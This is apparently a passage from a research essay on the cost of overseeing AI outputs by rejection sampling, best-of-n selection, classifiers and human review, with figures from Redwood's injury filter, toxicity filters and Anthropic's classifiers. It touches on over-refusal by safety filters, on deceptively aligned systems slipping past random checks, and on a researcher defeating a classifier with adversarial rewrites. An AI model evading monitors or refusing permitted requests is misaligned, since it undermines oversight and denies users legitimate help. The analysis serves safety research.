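Premise 3, that a check costs at least as much as a draw, is often false. The overseer can be much smaller than the generator. Even a model of the same size can usually judge a long answer faster and more cheaply than it can write one. Reading and writing take about the same computation per token, but the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, which uses the hardware more efficiently than writing them one at a time.

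But a more thorough check can take far more time and compute than a draw. Arbital's *ai control on cheap*, an essay on making aligned AI efficient, proposes spending several hours evaluating a decision that took the system a minute, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants as powerful as the system itself, but only to gather training data. If a developer did this for every output, o/g would be in the hundreds. An overseer made of several models can also take too much compute. Redwood Research thought that deploying an ensemble, in which several classifiers judge each output together, would definitely not be competitive.

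One reply is to put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. How much this saves depends on what the cheap check is used for. If the cheap classifier is added to the human-review case only to reject outputs, a person still has to approve everything the system releases. Even if the classifier catches every output the person would have rejected, the person still reviews one output per answer, so the cost falls only from $10.02 to about $5.02.

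Now suppose the classifier can also accept outputs, and passes only the doubtful ones, one draw in 1,000, to the person. Human review then costs half a cent per draw on average, and an accepted output costs about three cents, which is three times the rival's cost instead of 1,000 times. But nobody reviews the outputs the classifier accepts, so its mistakes reach the user.

Redwood Research therefore wanted a fast, conservative classifier to stand in for a slow test, such as a person examining an output for signs of something terrible. The classifier could reject many harmless outputs, as long as it never accepted a dangerous one and did not noticeably lower the quality of the results.

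In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had already tried such a substitute on three Atari games. A person watched an AI agent learn to play and blocked any move that would cause what the researchers defined as a catastrophe, replacing it with a safe one. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong, where it had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defences.

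The third game, Road Runner, was harder because the agent could lose a life on the first level in many different ways. The method cut deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames, but the agent still found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers estimated that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games. So a classifier can work well as a substitute when failures are easy to recognise, but teaching it to recognise a complicated kind of failure may take an impractical amount of human labour.

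A person can't check every step instead. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible for someone to watch an agent for 100 million steps. Even at the 0.1 seconds per label reported in *Look Before You Leap*, labeling that many steps would take about 2,800 hours.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes consulting a person only rarely. For every decision, the system predicts what a human overseer would say and acts on the prediction. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it also asks a real person, whose answer shows whether the prediction was right. If the person charges $5 per answer, this costs an average of 0.005 cents per decision, plus the cost of making the prediction. One person can then oversee many machines and think about each question for longer.

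The proposal replaces the human check with a prediction of its result, so its safety depends on how accurate the predictions are. The essay acknowledges that a system that understands people poorly may make mistakes a human overseer would have caught, and may have to consult people regularly to learn what they would say.

### Does every output need a check?

Whether every output needs a check, as premise 2 claims, depends on what the outputs can do. Ziegler told Filan that an AI system must never irrecoverably take control away from humanity, but that a low rate of recoverable failures might be acceptable. A program that suggests spellings is unlikely to cause a disaster, but one that can transfer a company's money or change the code on its servers might. A developer could therefore check only the transfers and code changes.

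If a system checks a share r of its outputs and releases the rest after one draw, its average tax is r times the tax on a checked output, assuming all draws cost the same. Checking 2% of outputs would cut the tax from 300% to 6% for an overseer as costly as the generator. With human review, the tax would still be about 2,000%. The developer could bring that down to 10% by having people review only about one output in 10,000.

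Choosing that output at random would provide little protection. In the same interview, Ziegler described a "deceptively aligned" system, which behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Such a system might fail at random, but so rarely that it would probably get through training without failing and then fail in deployment, where people use it far more. If an overseer checks a random 1% of outputs, each failure has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Random checks can reveal a recurring problem, but they are unlikely to stop the first disaster.

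The developer therefore needs to know in advance which outputs could be dangerous. Sometimes a simple rule is enough. If a program has no access to the bank account, its outputs can't directly transfer money. The rule is harder to write when a system can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Filan raised the possibility of a system that steers events into an untested situation and fails only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable and that the oversight should detect and stop it. But an overseer that skips the harmless-looking steps may never see the steering.

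A system can also go on needing checks after it has learned to behave well most of the time, so a developer may not be able to stop checking once it has a good record. Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had learned to play Pong while a person blocked its catastrophic moves, then removed the block and gave the agent large penalties for catastrophes instead. It learned to avoid most of them but never stopped causing them altogether, because it periodically forgot how bad they were and had to learn again. That was a small game-playing agent from 2017, and a modern system may not forget in the same way.

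Premise 2 is therefore weak for tools whose worst failures are limited, and much stronger for an agent that can take many kinds of action with lasting effects.

### What if the rival also draws many samples?

Premise 1, that the rival pays for only one draw, may be false, because a developer with no interest in safety may also draw many outputs to get a better answer. WebGPT, for example, used up to 64 draws per question. Against such a rival, some of the cost of redrawing is not an alignment tax, because the rival pays it too.

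Suppose the rival draws 16 candidates and uses the one it ranks highest. The overseen system can also draw 16, then show them to the overseer in order of rank until the overseer accepts one. If the overseer accepts half of all candidates, regardless of rank, it needs about two checks on average. If a check costs as much as a draw, the overseen system spends the equivalent of 18 draws to the rival's 16, so the tax is 12.5% rather than 300%. (This ignores the cost of ranking, which both systems incur.) The overseen system does lose some quality, because half the time it can't use its top-ranked candidate.

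The rival may also spend more on a single draw, for example by having the model reason at length before it answers. If this raises the cost of a draw from one cent to 20 cents, and checking the final answer still costs one cent, o/g falls from 1 to 0.05. With half the draws rejected, the tax falls from 300% to 110%. It can't fall below 100% this way, because the system still has to draw twice on average. It will fall less if the overseer has to read the reasoning too.

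Expensive checks impose a large tax even when the rival draws many samples. If the draws cost 16 cents, two human reviews at $5 each would add $10, a tax of 6,250%. And when one draw answers a simple question well, the rival has no reason to pay for more.

### Will people pay for reliability?

Premise 5, that people choose the cheaper system, leaves open how much cheaper the rival has to be. In some markets a small difference could be enough. Suppose a company sells an answer for $1, spends 95 cents on running the model, and can't raise its price. A tax of 2% adds 1.9 cents to its costs and cuts its profit by 38%. If a rival can sell an equally good answer without the check, the company has a strong reason to drop the check too.

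Developers have paid a great deal for oversight elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of self-driving cars whose human drivers take over when they expect the system to drive badly. A developer who puts a driver in every car pays for all the labour the system is supposed to save. That makes sense while the technology is new and a crash could kill someone, but it would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi service.

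The researchers also mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. They thought people monitoring it in real time could have prevented this. A chatbot is worth little if its owner soon has to withdraw it, even though it may be cheaper to run without checks.

Customers can pay for reliability only if they can recognise it. Someone who uses a system 50 times a day will quickly notice if it fails once in 20 uses. If it fails once in ten million, almost no customer will ever see a failure, and an unchecked system will look as reliable as a checked one. Tay's failures were frequent and public, but the rare catastrophes that make it important to check every output are much harder for buyers to notice. Buyers are therefore least likely to pay for protection against them.

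The essay *ai control on cheap* is more optimistic about what society would tolerate. Its author guessed that people could coordinate well enough for aligned AI to be 10% more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive, without serious harm. If that is right, the 2% tax would be acceptable but the 300% tax would not.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument does not need all five premises. If every output needs a check that costs as much as a draw, the tax is at least 100% against a rival that draws once, even if the overseer never rejects anything. Frequent rejection is also enough by itself, since the tax is again 100% if checks are free but the overseer rejects half of the draws. A tax this large therefore requires expensive checks on most outputs, frequent rejections, or a combination.

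If checks are cheap and rejections are rare, the alignment tax is only a few percent. The argument then succeeds only if buyers or developers will abandon a safer system over that difference, as they might in a market with thin profits and no rules. If the tax is larger, the argument can succeed even if people are willing to pay something for safety.

Assuming that the rival draws only once changes the size of the tax, but often doesn't change whether the tax is too high. If the rival draws 16 times, a model-based overseer can become affordable, but a person who reviews every answer remains too expensive. The argument is most convincing when a person must approve each of a large number of cheap outputs, and least convincing when the overseer is a cheap classifier that rarely rejects anything and can be trusted alone.

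### Delay

Checking also takes time, which the cost formula leaves out. If a draw takes time s and a check takes time c, and the system makes attempts one at a time, an accepted output takes (s + c)/a on average. If a generator answers in five seconds and a person takes ten minutes to review each answer and rejects half of them, an accepted answer would take about 20 minutes on average, compared with five seconds for the rival.

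A developer can recover some of this time by making several attempts at once. With an acceptance rate of 50%, eight draws have only a 1 in 256 chance of all failing. If eight overseers check them at the same time, the user almost always waits for just one draw and one check. But the system now makes eight attempts instead of an average of two, so when a check costs as much as a draw, the tax rises from 300% to about 1,500%.

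Extra money can't eliminate the time a check takes, and hiring more people shortens a ten-minute review only if they can divide the work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method could not work for real-world tasks that are inherently fast, because a person has no time to intervene. They slowed down the Atari games so that the human overseer could keep up, but noted that slowing down a computer task could also make the agent learn too slowly for the method to be practical.

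Asking people only occasionally avoids most of this delay. *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes a system that acts at once on its prediction of the human verdict, and the person can give the real verdict long afterwards. That verdict can improve later predictions, but it comes too late to stop the action. This may be good enough for a draft that someone can correct the next day, but a person has to check an irreversible payment before the system makes it.

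Delays add up when each step depends on the one before. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to complete a task and has to wait for approval before each one. A classifier that takes one second per check adds a little over three minutes. A person who takes ten minutes per check adds more than 33 hours, even if they approve every step and start each review immediately. Extra reviewers can't start on later steps, because the agent hasn't produced them yet. A laboratory running a month-long research project might accept the extra day and a half, but a customer waiting for the agent to book a flight would not.

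## How many samples have to be drawn

The case against rejection sampling depends heavily on how often the overseer accepts a draw. For a single prompt with acceptance rate a, the system needs an average of 1/a draws to get an accepted output. That is about 1.05 draws if the overseer accepts 95% of them and 20 if it accepts 5%.

Some answers take many more draws than the average. If a is the acceptance rate, the probability that the first k draws all fail is (1 − a)^k. At 95% acceptance, only one answer in 400 needs more than two draws. At 5% acceptance, about one in 20 needs more than 58, nearly three times the mean of 20.

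### Why the average acceptance rate misleads

Acceptance rates differ from prompt to prompt, and averaging them hides most of the cost. Suppose the overseer accepts 95% of draws on nine tenths of the prompts and 5% on the remaining tenth. The average acceptance rate is 0.86, which suggests 1/0.86 = 1.16 draws per answer. The true mean is

0.9 × 1/0.95 + 0.1 × 1/0.05 = 2.95.

If checking a sample takes as much compute as drawing one, this changes the alignment tax from about 130% to about 490%. The difficult tenth of the prompts accounts for about two thirds of all draws.

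The mean of 1/a, where a is a prompt's acceptance rate, is at least as large as 1 divided by the mean of a, and the two are equal only if every prompt has the same acceptance rate. Rare prompts with very low acceptance rates can therefore account for most of the draws. If one prompt in 1,000 has an acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, it adds ten draws to the mean while lowering the average acceptance rate by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who tests an overseer on one draw per prompt would hardly notice that drop. To find the mean number of draws, the developer has to run the whole loop and divide the total number of draws by the number of answers.

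Limiting the number of draws reduces computation. In the example above, a limit of ten would reduce the mean from 2.95 to 1.75 draws per prompt, but the system would return nothing for about 6% of prompts. The developer may want this if the difficult prompts are requests for help with a weapon. If they are hard but legitimate questions, the limit saves computation but makes the system less able to answer them.

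### Tasks of many steps

Long tasks need many more samples if the overseer judges only complete attempts. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task, and the overseer would accept each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All 50 steps pass with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the agent needs about 194 attempts on average. If the overseer waits until the end of each attempt, the agent takes about 9,700 steps in total. Abandoning each attempt at its first bad step reduces this to about 1,930.

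If the overseer can instead reject a single step and have the agent redraw only that step, each step takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 draws on average. The whole task then takes about 56 draws, 11% more than without an overseer.

This saving depends on two conditions. The overseer must be able to judge each step without seeing the rest of the attempt, which it can't do when harm comes from a series of steps that each look harmless. It must also be able to stop a step before it takes effect, because an agent can't redraw an e-mail it has already sent. If the harm shows only after a step has run, the developer needs a way to undo the step or a simulated environment to test it in.

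Even when both conditions hold, an acceptable step can lead to a dead end, where hardly any next step is acceptable and the agent has to go back more than one step. An overseer can avoid some dead ends by predicting how an unfinished attempt will turn out, as Einbinder and colleagues' token-by-token filter does.

The figure of 194 attempts also depends on the steps failing independently. Suppose instead that one attempt in ten is bad at every step and the other nine are entirely good. The overseer still rejects a tenth of all steps, but it accepts nine attempts in ten, so the developer has to draw only 1.11 whole attempts on average to get one accepted. Real tasks probably lie between these extremes, so a developer can't work out how many whole attempts it will need from the acceptance rate of single steps alone.

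### Distance from the generator

Researchers often describe a filter's strength by how far it moves the system's outputs away from the generator's, usually measured by KL divergence. If the generator produces output y with probability π(y) and the filtered system produces it with probability q(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/π(y)) over the filtered system's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

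Rejection sampling divides the probability of every accepted output by a. The ratio q(y)/π(y) is therefore 1/a for all of them, and the KL divergence is log(1/a), or −log a. Since the mean number of draws is also 1/a,

mean number of draws = e^KL.

Each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove that no distribution confined to accepted outputs is closer to the generator's than the filtered one. Einbinder and colleagues proved the same result for single tokens, and *THINKSAFE* extends it to whole outputs. The paper also shows that filtering can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − a, where a is the acceptance rate. If the overseer accepts 95% of the draws for a prompt, filtering can lower the average quality score by at most 0.05. A high acceptance rate therefore limits both the loss of ability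 and the computation needed for redrawing.

Best-of-n has a similar formula. Rank every output by its percentile u among the generator's outputs, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The highest of n draws has probability density n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n makes an output at percentile u more or less likely by that factor. The average of the factor's logarithm is

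KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is exact if the scores vary continuously, so that no two draws ever tie. Many papers treated it as always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is an upper bound for language models, which have a finite number of possible outputs. The bound is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, meaning that n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely output.

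Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a system that always gives the higher-scoring output, which is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula, however, gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The table compares the two methods at equal KL divergence, using the formula for best-of-n.

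| KL divergence | Acceptance rate | Mean draws with rejection sampling | Draws with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 nats | 50% | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| 2.3 nats | 10% | 10 | About 26 |
| 4.6 nats | 1% | 100 | About 271 |
| 10 nats | 0.0045% | About 22,000 | About 60,000 |

The last row matters because trained models do move that far. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before results began to worsen on the true objective. To match that distance, best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer, whereas the trained model needs one. Training has changed the distribution the model draws from, and the developer trains it only once.

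This comparison makes sampling look worse than it is, because distance from the generator has no value in itself. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n improved answers at least as much per nat as reinforcement learning did. Matching the quality of a trained model may therefore take far fewer than 60,000 draws. They also found that n below 1,000 could give very good trade-offs. However, even 100 draws per answer would be too expensive for most products.

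A safety filter may not have to move the outputs far. An overseer that accepts 95% of draws moves them by 0.05 nats. The exponential growth also applies only when whole outputs are drawn. In the 50-step task, filtering moves the agent's behaviour by 5.3 nats whether the overseer rejects single steps or complete attempts. Rejecting complete attempts takes e^5.3, or about 194, attempts, while rejecting single steps requires only 11% more draws than no filtering.

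### Coverage

Sampling can only find answers that the generator produces at least occasionally. Researchers call the generator's tendency to produce good answers its coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by comparing the generator with a better system π* that one would like to match:

C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the outputs of π*.

A large C means poor coverage. If π* is the generator restricted to acceptable outputs, the ratio is always 1/a, so C is the mean number of draws. The more general definition also covers systems that give some acceptable answers extra weight. If the scorer is accurate, best-of-n can come within a small margin ε of the better system's average score with on the order of C/ε draws. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this result.

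Suppose a generator writes a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts. Even a perfect overseer would have to reject about a million drafts to get a correct proof. But this low success rate doesn't necessarily add to the alignment tax, because the unaligned rival uses the same generator and needs about as many attempts. The tax comes only from answers that the rival could use but the overseer rejects.

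### When more draws make the answer worse

If the scorer is imperfect, drawing more outputs can lower the quality of the one selected. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n outputs scores higher than a single ordinary output with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 98.5% for n = 64. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the best of 64 answers only 68% of the time. Part of that gap may come from people disagreeing, but some probably comes from answers that the scorer rated higher than people did.

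Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect using a fixed reward model in place of humans. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the fixed model's judgements, then selected outputs by the imperfect model's scores and checked how the fixed model rated them. Pushing the imperfect model's score too high can lower the fixed model's score, and they found that the relationship followed a different mathematical form for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

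Huang and colleagues explain why this happens with best-of-n. The more outputs a system draws, the more rare and unusual ones it finds, and scorers are most often wrong about those. An unusual output with a mistakenly high score then beats the good ones. If ε is the scorer's typical error on the generator's outputs, the average true score falls short of the better system's by at most roughly

C/N + ε√N,

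where N is the number of draws, true scores run from 0 to 1, and constants and logarithms are left out. The C/N term shrinks as the system finds better candidates. The ε√N term grows as it finds more of the scorer's mistakes.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression is 1.03 at 10 draws, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to 0.19 at about 160 draws and is back at 1 by 10,000. The constants are missing, so these figures show only the shape of the curve, but Huang and colleagues also prove that the actual loss can grow this way. A developer usually doesn't know where the low point is, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

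In their experiments, whether drawing many samples improved accuracy depended on the scorer. They had the small language model Phi-3-Mini draw 8,192 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the highest-scoring one. Compared with a single draw, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the weakest of four scorers and 13.1% higher with the largest.

Even with a threshold, each redraw on a prompt with few acceptable outputs gives the overseer another chance to accept a bad one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) controls this risk by drawing small batches and adjusting the threshold from batch to batch. The same loop can instead save time by stopping as soon as a batch contains a good enough answer, but developers have to trade that speed against reliability.

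Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, inference-time pessimism. The system draws a set of outputs and uses their scores to calculate a cut-off. It then goes through draws one at a time, rejects any that score below the cut-off, and accepts the others with a probability that rises with their score. A setting β limits how much more likely this procedure can make any output than it was under the generator, which keeps a rare output with a mistakenly high score from being chosen too often. Once there are enough draws, adding more doesn't weaken the guarantee.

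The number of draws also depends on the choice of penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. A similar method that penalises KL divergence could need e^10, or about 22,000.

Pessimism is most useful as protection against a bad scorer. With the weakest scorer on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which was within the margin of error. With the largest scorer, it did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-n. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant.

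Block, who worked on that paper, partly defended best-of-n a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block judge a system by its win rate, meaning how often its output beats one from the generator, and measure the scorer's error by how often it puts two typical outputs in the wrong order. By these standards, no method that samples and scores outputs can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They agree that best-of-n still exploits the scorer's errors when n is too large.

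Win rate is a better measure for a writing assistant than for safety oversight, because it counts a slightly worse answer the same as a disastrous one. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier examples against best-of-n depended on a few rare outputs that greatly affect the average score but hardly affect the win rate. A safety overseer most needs to catch those outputs.

### Quantilizers

Sriraman and Block also suggest a simple way to keep a large number of draws from doing damage. The system picks an output at random from the top 1/M by score, instead of using the one with the highest score. With 10,000 draws and M = 100, it picks at random from the best 100. Drawing more outputs then only makes the estimate of where the top 1% begins more precise.

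Alignment researchers call a system that follows this rule a quantilizer. It samples from the top fraction q of the actions that some ordinary process would produce, where q = 1/M. If the system already knows the score that marks the top fraction, this is rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of q, and it takes 1/q draws on average. Because the cut-off is relative, a quantilizer returns an output even on a prompt where every output is unacceptable, so it does not replace an overseer that can reject them all.

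A quantilizer is attractive because it limits harm however bad the scorer is. Sampling from the top fraction q makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as in an ordinary draw. If an ordinary draw causes a disaster with probability h, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most h/q, even if the scorer ranks every disastrous output at the top. With h at one in a million and q at 1%, the limit is one in 10,000. Best-of-n has a similar limit of n × h, but that limit rises with every extra draw.

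If the generator would often do something terrible, h is large and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. An agent that takes 50 steps and picks each from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of steps up to 10^50 times as likely as before, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up is an open question. It gives up very little if performance is measured by how often it beats an ordinary draw, since its win rate by the scorer's ranking is 1 − q/2, or 99.5% for q = 1%. That may be enough for writing summaries, where the best answer in a million is probably not much better than the best in a hundred. But if only one plan in a million solves a problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks a successful plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000, while a rival trained to find the highest-scoring plan might succeed every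 time.

A smaller q would recover some of that performance but would also raise the limit on harm. To choose q sensibly, a developer has to know how rare the valuable plans are and how rare the disastrous ones are.

### Drawing fewer samples

Several recent methods reduce the number of draws by scoring outputs before they are complete. Blockwise best-of-n draws several versions of the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves a similar balance between score and KL divergence to standard best-of-n with an n about ten times smaller. They also mention speculative rejection, which speeds up best-of-n by dropping candidates that score badly partway through. Both methods need a scorer that works on unfinished text, and blockwise selection runs the scorer more often.

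*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies rejection sampling to each step of generation. The system predicts how well the finished output would score and accepts the step with probability e^(v − B), where v is the predicted value and B is the highest value possible. The expected number of draws at each step is roughly 1 divided by the acceptance rate, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. But if v is usually 5 below B, the system accepts fewer than 1% of its draws and needs about 150 per step.

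They improve on this by learning a lower ceiling for each situation, based on how well outputs are likely to turn out from that point. If v is usually only 1 below the new ceiling, about three draws per step are enough. A step's value will sometimes exceed its ceiling, and then the outputs no longer follow the intended distribution exactly. A setting lets the developer trade accuracy for speed.

In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method achieved similar results with a seventh as many model queries as best-of-n and about a twelfth as many as ordinary rejection sampling. The reduction was smaller on a diffusion language model, which produces text by revising it repeatedly instead of writing one word at a time. In a test with a fixed prompt on that model, the method needed 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-n.

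Yu and colleagues improve later draws by adding each draft that scores above a threshold to the generator's prompt. They treat a language model as a mixture of answering styles, some better suited to a given question than others. Suppose the generator uses a suitable style 5% of the time, that this style produces a good answer 20% of the time, and that the other styles never do. Without examples, the generator needs about 100 draws to produce a good answer. Once good drafts in the prompt have made clear which style to use, it needs about five.

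The method can't do better than the best style the generator has learned. It also relies on the scorer, since a bad draft with a high score would steer later draws in the wrong direction. Each draw depends on earlier ones, so the system can't make them all at once on separate machines, and a user may wait longer for an answer even though it takes less compute.

A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by changing the instructions. Lee and colleagues told a model that a harmful prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, so that more of its responses would pass their safety filter. This takes little extra compute, but it changes the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs. For example, a model might originally have given a careful answer to a borderline medical question in one draw out of ten. With an instruction to refuse, the first draw would probably pass the filter, but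 the user would get a refusal instead of the careful answer.

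## What filtering has cost in experiments and in use

In measured cases, filtered answers have taken from about 1% more compute than unchecked ones to more than ten times as much. The low figure is for a filter on a commercial chatbot that rarely refuses anything, and the high one is from an experiment in which six copies of a model voted on every draft. Redwood's story filter falls in between, at about two draws per accepted sentence.

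### The story filter

Ziegler and colleagues used injuries in stories as a stand-in for the catastrophes that an AI system must never cause. They chose injuries because ordinary people could recognise most of them and small models could attempt the task. They counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, as well as any sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

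The researchers trained four versions of the classifier. They trained the first only on ordinary story excerpts and the later ones also on adversarial examples, which are descriptions of injuries worded so that an earlier version would miss them. People wrote some of these by hand, a language model paraphrased others, and contractors produced the rest with a tool that suggested word substitutions. For each version, the researchers did 25 training runs of 12 hours each on a single graphics processor and kept the best result. That comes to 300 processor-hours per classifier, in addition to the work of more than 100 people who labelled excerpts, and neither amount depends on how much the classifier is later used.

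The researchers wanted the strictest threshold that would not noticeably lower the stories' quality. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered continuations and picked the better one or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each. The researchers could then simulate any threshold by keeping only the continuations that passed it and counting how often those won. A win rate of 50% means that filtering does no harm to quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which they were 95% confident that the win rate was above 48%.

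They then tested each filter on 5,000 prompts, comparing one filtered continuation with one unfiltered continuation per prompt. If the filter accepted none of 100 draws, they counted that as a loss.

| Examples the classifier learned from | Threshold | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless continuations rejected | Preference for filtered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
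| Also hand-written adversarial examples | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Also paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Also tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

All four scores are slightly below 50%, with margins of error of about 0.7 points. Filtering may therefore have made the stories a little worse, but probably by no more than about 1.5 points. This is a small loss for a filter that rejects a quarter of all harmless sentences. A story can continue in many ways, so losing one rarely matters. One harmless sentence that a classifier rejected described a large red button on the back of a truck.

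Filtering took more draws than the rejection rate on random samples suggests. The classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen continuations, which would imply 1/0.75, or 1.33, draws per accepted continuation. In the full loop, they rejected 50–60%, so each accepted continuation took between 2 and 2.5 draws. The rate was higher in the loop because it draws most often on the prompts where it keeps failing, while the 25% figure weights every prompt equally.

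On some prompts, rejection sampling never succeeded. In one, creatures with glowing purple eyes bared their teeth at a group of soldiers, and the classifier rejected every continuation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the alignment tax. The classifier had 304 million parameters and the generator 2.7 billion. If compute is proportional to size, checking a continuation takes about 11% as much compute as drawing one. With 2 to 2.5 draws per accepted continuation, the tax is about 120% to 180%. It would be only 11% if the classifier never rejected anything, so nearly all of the tax comes from redrawing.

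In September 2022, Redwood Research published a correction saying that its first announcement of the project had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury, but it had fallen well short. Failures still appeared in random samples, and training on adversarial examples had not made them rarer. After the paper came out, a researcher spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to construct a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

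Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of its contractors' adversarial examples. It also thought its own training choices might explain the weak results, so it did not conclude that a robust filter was impossible. Filtering that took 2 to 2.5 draws rarely failed on ordinary stories, but it could not withstand a deliberate search for failures.

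The loss of quality may not be as small on other tasks either. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of their filter's reliability to the very strict thresholds they could use for story-writing, and said researchers still needed to test whether such strict thresholds were possible for other kinds of writing.

### What a filter removes by mistake

An average quality score can hide serious damage to a small share of outputs. Suppose a story filter's outputs lost every comparison on one prompt in 100, and the filter had no effect on the others. Its outputs would still win 49.5% of comparisons overall, about the same as with the real filters. To find the damage, a developer has to look at what the filter rejects.

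In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied filtering for toxic language, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. One of their methods drew up to four continuations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and used the first one that a classifier scored below 1% for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. They stopped at four to limit the computation.

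The filter reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective API, a separate classifier that websites use to moderate comments. The researchers drew 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as more likely toxic than not. Filtering cut the share of such prompts from 44% to 5% among non-toxic prompts, and from 87% to 31% among toxic ones. Human raters noticed little change in how grammatical, comprehensible or relevant the text was.

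However, after the strongest measures against toxicity, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic were harmless in the raters' view.

This can happen even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones, so about 9% of its flags are mistakes. If a better generator produces only one toxic text in 1,000, the classifier flags about one toxic text and ten harmless ones, so more than 90% of its flags are mistakes. An overseer that stays the same while its generator improves will reject fewer outputs, but a larger share of its rejections will be mistakes.

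The mistakes were also more common for some subjects than others. Welbl and colleagues trained one model on text stripped of everything even mildly toxic. Of that model's continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Earlier research had linked such errors to the classifiers' training data, where words for particular groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. The researchers also found that tweets in African-American English were more likely to be classified as toxic. A filter built on such a classifier would suppress harmless writing by and about some groups more than others.

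One common measure of a language model's quality would hardly register this. A model's loss on a text measures how improbable the model finds it, averaged over the tokens. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts any given text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most

−(ln ε)/n,

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Filtering lowers the text's probability at most by the factor ε, and the average spreads that reduction over all n tokens. Suppose a filter rejected 99% of texts that mention female actors. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046, about 2% of this model's usual loss of 2.4. The filter would have removed nearly everything on the subject with almost no effect on the score.

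Filtering the training data instead avoids having to redraw samples, but it can make the model less capable. The strictest version of this method kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on a test of predicting missing words fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its predictions worsened most on text about marginalised ethnic groups and on tweets in African-American English.

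### Filters on a commercial chatbot

Anthropic has published the costs of filters it built for its Claude models to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain restricted chemicals.

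Unlike oversight by rejection sampling, the filters refuse without drawing another response, and they guard against people misusing the model rather than the model misbehaving by itself. Their main drawbacks in use are therefore the compute needed for checking and the harmless requests they refuse.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it increased compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

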